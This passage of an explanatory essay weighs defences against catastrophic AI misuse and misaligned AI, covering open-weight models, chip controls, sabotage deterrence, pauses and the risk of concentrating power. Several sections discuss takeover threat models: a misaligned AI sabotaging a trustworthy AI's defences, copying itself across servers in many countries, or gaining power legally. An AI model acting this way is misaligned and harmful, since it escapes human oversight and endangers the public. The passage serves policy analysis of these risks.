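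Most organisations don't get early access, and some people think open-weight models help these organisations defend themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

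Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will be enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several new dangers might also arrive within a few years, along with political and economic turmoil. She is even less hopeful about an AI that tries to take over, because people have long dealt with criminals using new tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

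### Whether six months is a long lead

A lead in AI capability protects people only if the leading AI is on their side. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about the case in which a misaligned AI is six months ahead of a trustworthy one.

Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI would lose to a stronger, untrustworthy one, which might think of a plan the other had missed or find a way to sabotage its defences. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of one another even while AI was rapidly speeding up research. But at least one of them would have to make its AI trustworthy, and he expects that extra work to set a company back by more than three months.

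Davidson is less worried, because an attacker would still need years of construction. He also sees a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project, since one company with a trustworthy AI might be enough to protect everyone.

They could both be right about different attacks. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed, which could easily be decisive in an attack that depended on new ideas. Factories can't speed up nearly as much. If an AI needed ten years, the low end of Lee's estimate, to build enough robots, six months would be only 5% of that time, and the defenders could probably catch up.

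Davidson's argument is therefore strong if the AI needs an army of robots, but much weaker if it breaks into computers or threatens people with a pathogen, because neither requires building much.

### What a defensive AI is allowed to do

The law may also prevent defenders from making full use of a better AI, because defenders obey laws against entering computers without permission and attackers don't. A security company's AI can clean up its customers' computers because they have agreed to it. In most countries it would be a crime for the same AI to enter a stranger's computer and remove an attacker's program, even if the stranger would be grateful.

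Police can sometimes act on a server without its owner's consent. In 2021 an American court allowed the FBI to delete malicious programs from hundreds of private servers before telling their owners. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the attackers in. A court's permission also usually applies only within its own country, so if an AI had copied itself to servers in 50 countries, defenders might have to deal with each country's legal system.

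An AI would be even harder to act against if it gained power legally, by earning money, winning contracts and advising politicians. Nobody would have legal grounds to stop it until it broke a law, and its owners might want it to succeed.

Governments could change the rules, or have their police and armed forces, which already have wider powers, run the defensive AI. But an AI with permission to enter any computer would be extremely dangerous if it were misaligned, or if the government used it against its opponents.

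### Bostrom's four responses

If people can't defend against an attack, they have to prevent it. Bostrom discusses four ways to make a vulnerable world safer:

| Response | What it would do | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict technological development | Keep anyone from inventing or spreading the dangerous technology | Every capable country has to take part, and people lose the benefits |
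| Change people's motives | Leave fewer people who want to cause mass destruction | A few who still want to may be enough |
| Establish extremely effective preventive policing | Stop individuals and small groups before they act | Constant surveillance of everyone |
| Establish effective global governance | Stop states from starting wars or dangerous races | States have to give up some of their independence |

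Changing motives would achieve little by itself. By the earlier formula, if half of those who would have attacked changed their minds, the time until the chance of an attack reached 50% would only double, from about 8 months to 16 with 100,000 capable actors.

Bostrom shows how far preventive policing might have to go by imagining that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He treats the possibility of a vulnerable world as a reason for such measures, though other reasons could outweigh it.

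Surveillance of this kind might catch a terrorist in a home laboratory, but it would miss a misaligned AI planning inside a data centre, at least until the AI asked a person for help. Governments would have to monitor the computers to catch it earlier.

### Guarding the chips and threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes controls on AI itself to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. States would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, companies would protect their models' weights from theft, and safeguards would block harmful requests. The proposal treats chips like uranium, as a scarce physical thing that governments can count.

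The nuclear comparison also shows how much effort such controls can take. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These efforts worked to some extent because fissile material is so hard to get.

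Advanced chips are concentrated enough that some control over access to them is possible. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet the best open-weight model is Chinese. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot, a Chinese company, of using banned American chips. Either the ban failed to keep these chips from Moonshot, or Moonshot came within months of the leading models without them.

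Toner thinks chip controls can realistically limit who builds data centres for training the strongest models, since these may need hundreds of thousands of chips, but are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence to restrain rival governments. A state that raced to build superintelligence would endanger the others, because it might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them. The others would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from secret cyberattacks on its training to physical attacks on its data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to race ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, states would build data centres far from cities, let others see what happens inside them, and tell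 one another how they would escalate.

The threat of sabotage could slow a race between superpowers, but a mistaken accusation could start a war. The threat also works best if software stays easy to attack. If Buterin is right that AI can make important software very secure, secret sabotage will become difficult, and missiles may be the only option states have left. The threat also would not stop a terrorist group that had already downloaded a model.

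The American government has so far restricted closed models more than open ones. According to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, it had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn in June 2026. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. According to The Next Web, the government's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of new models reportedly leaves out open ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped Moonshot from releasing its model.

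### Slowing development

Slowing AI development could give defenders more time, depending on who slows down. If every developer paused for a year, people could spend that year building defences against capabilities they already saw coming. If only the leading companies paused, open-weight developers would keep catching up. A company with a five-month lead would lose it after about five months, and defenders would lose their early access to better models.

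A pause therefore has to cover almost everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that voluntary pauses by companies won't change governments' interest in using AI for military dominance. A pause would also delay medicines and other benefits, and it would achieve little if nobody used the time to prepare.

Kokotajlo wants countries to govern the development of AGI together, and thinks this is reasonably likely to work even if attack is generally easier than defence. Noah Weinberger, a politics student who joined the discussion, was doubtful. He pointed out that any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and that two of them, the United States and China, are racing to build AGI.

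The United States and China might find it easier to reach a narrower agreement to work together against the misuse of AI by groups other than states. Neither government would gain from a terrorist group having a pathogen, so they could cooperate on this while still competing. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* considers whether such cooperation is possible. It was written by some of the experts from the two countries who have met regularly since 2019 to discuss AI and national security.

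### The objection that prevention concentrates power

The strictest of these remedies would make a government very hard to vote out or overthrow, because it could watch everyone and would be the only one allowed to use the best AI. A dictator could also seize the system, as Buterin fears a powerful AI might, and would then face no rival of equal strength.

Some people reply that rule by a few people may be the lesser danger. If even one cheap weapon exists that nobody can defend against, giving everyone powerful AI means that sooner or later someone will use it. They add that rule by a few might turn out tolerably well. AI could create so much wealth that the rulers could give everyone a comfortable life for a tiny share of it, so only some of them would have to care about other people. Rulers who didn't care couldn't easily get rid of those who did, because each would have weapons that deterred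 the others, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the United States.

This reply depends on some of the rulers staying generous indefinitely. If they stopped, people would have no way to replace them. People could also be comfortable without being free, and many would object to constant surveillance even under a generous government.

How much prevention is worthwhile depends on how large the danger is. Suppose strict controls cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 2% but add a 5% chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk falls from 10% to 7%. But if the controls cut the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 1%, the total risk rises from 4% to 6%. Two people who care equally about freedom and survival could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the danger.

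Some forms of prevention concentrate power less than others. Kokotajlo compares the body he has in mind to the Security Council, in which several governments share control, and he agrees with Buterin that building a single dominant AI is a worrying plan. Toner's short delays would not require watching the whole population. Governments may find it harder to choose mild measures if they wait. After an attack that killed millions, frightened people would probably accept much harsher controls than they would today, as in Bostrom's story of cities after the invention of easily made nuclear weapons.
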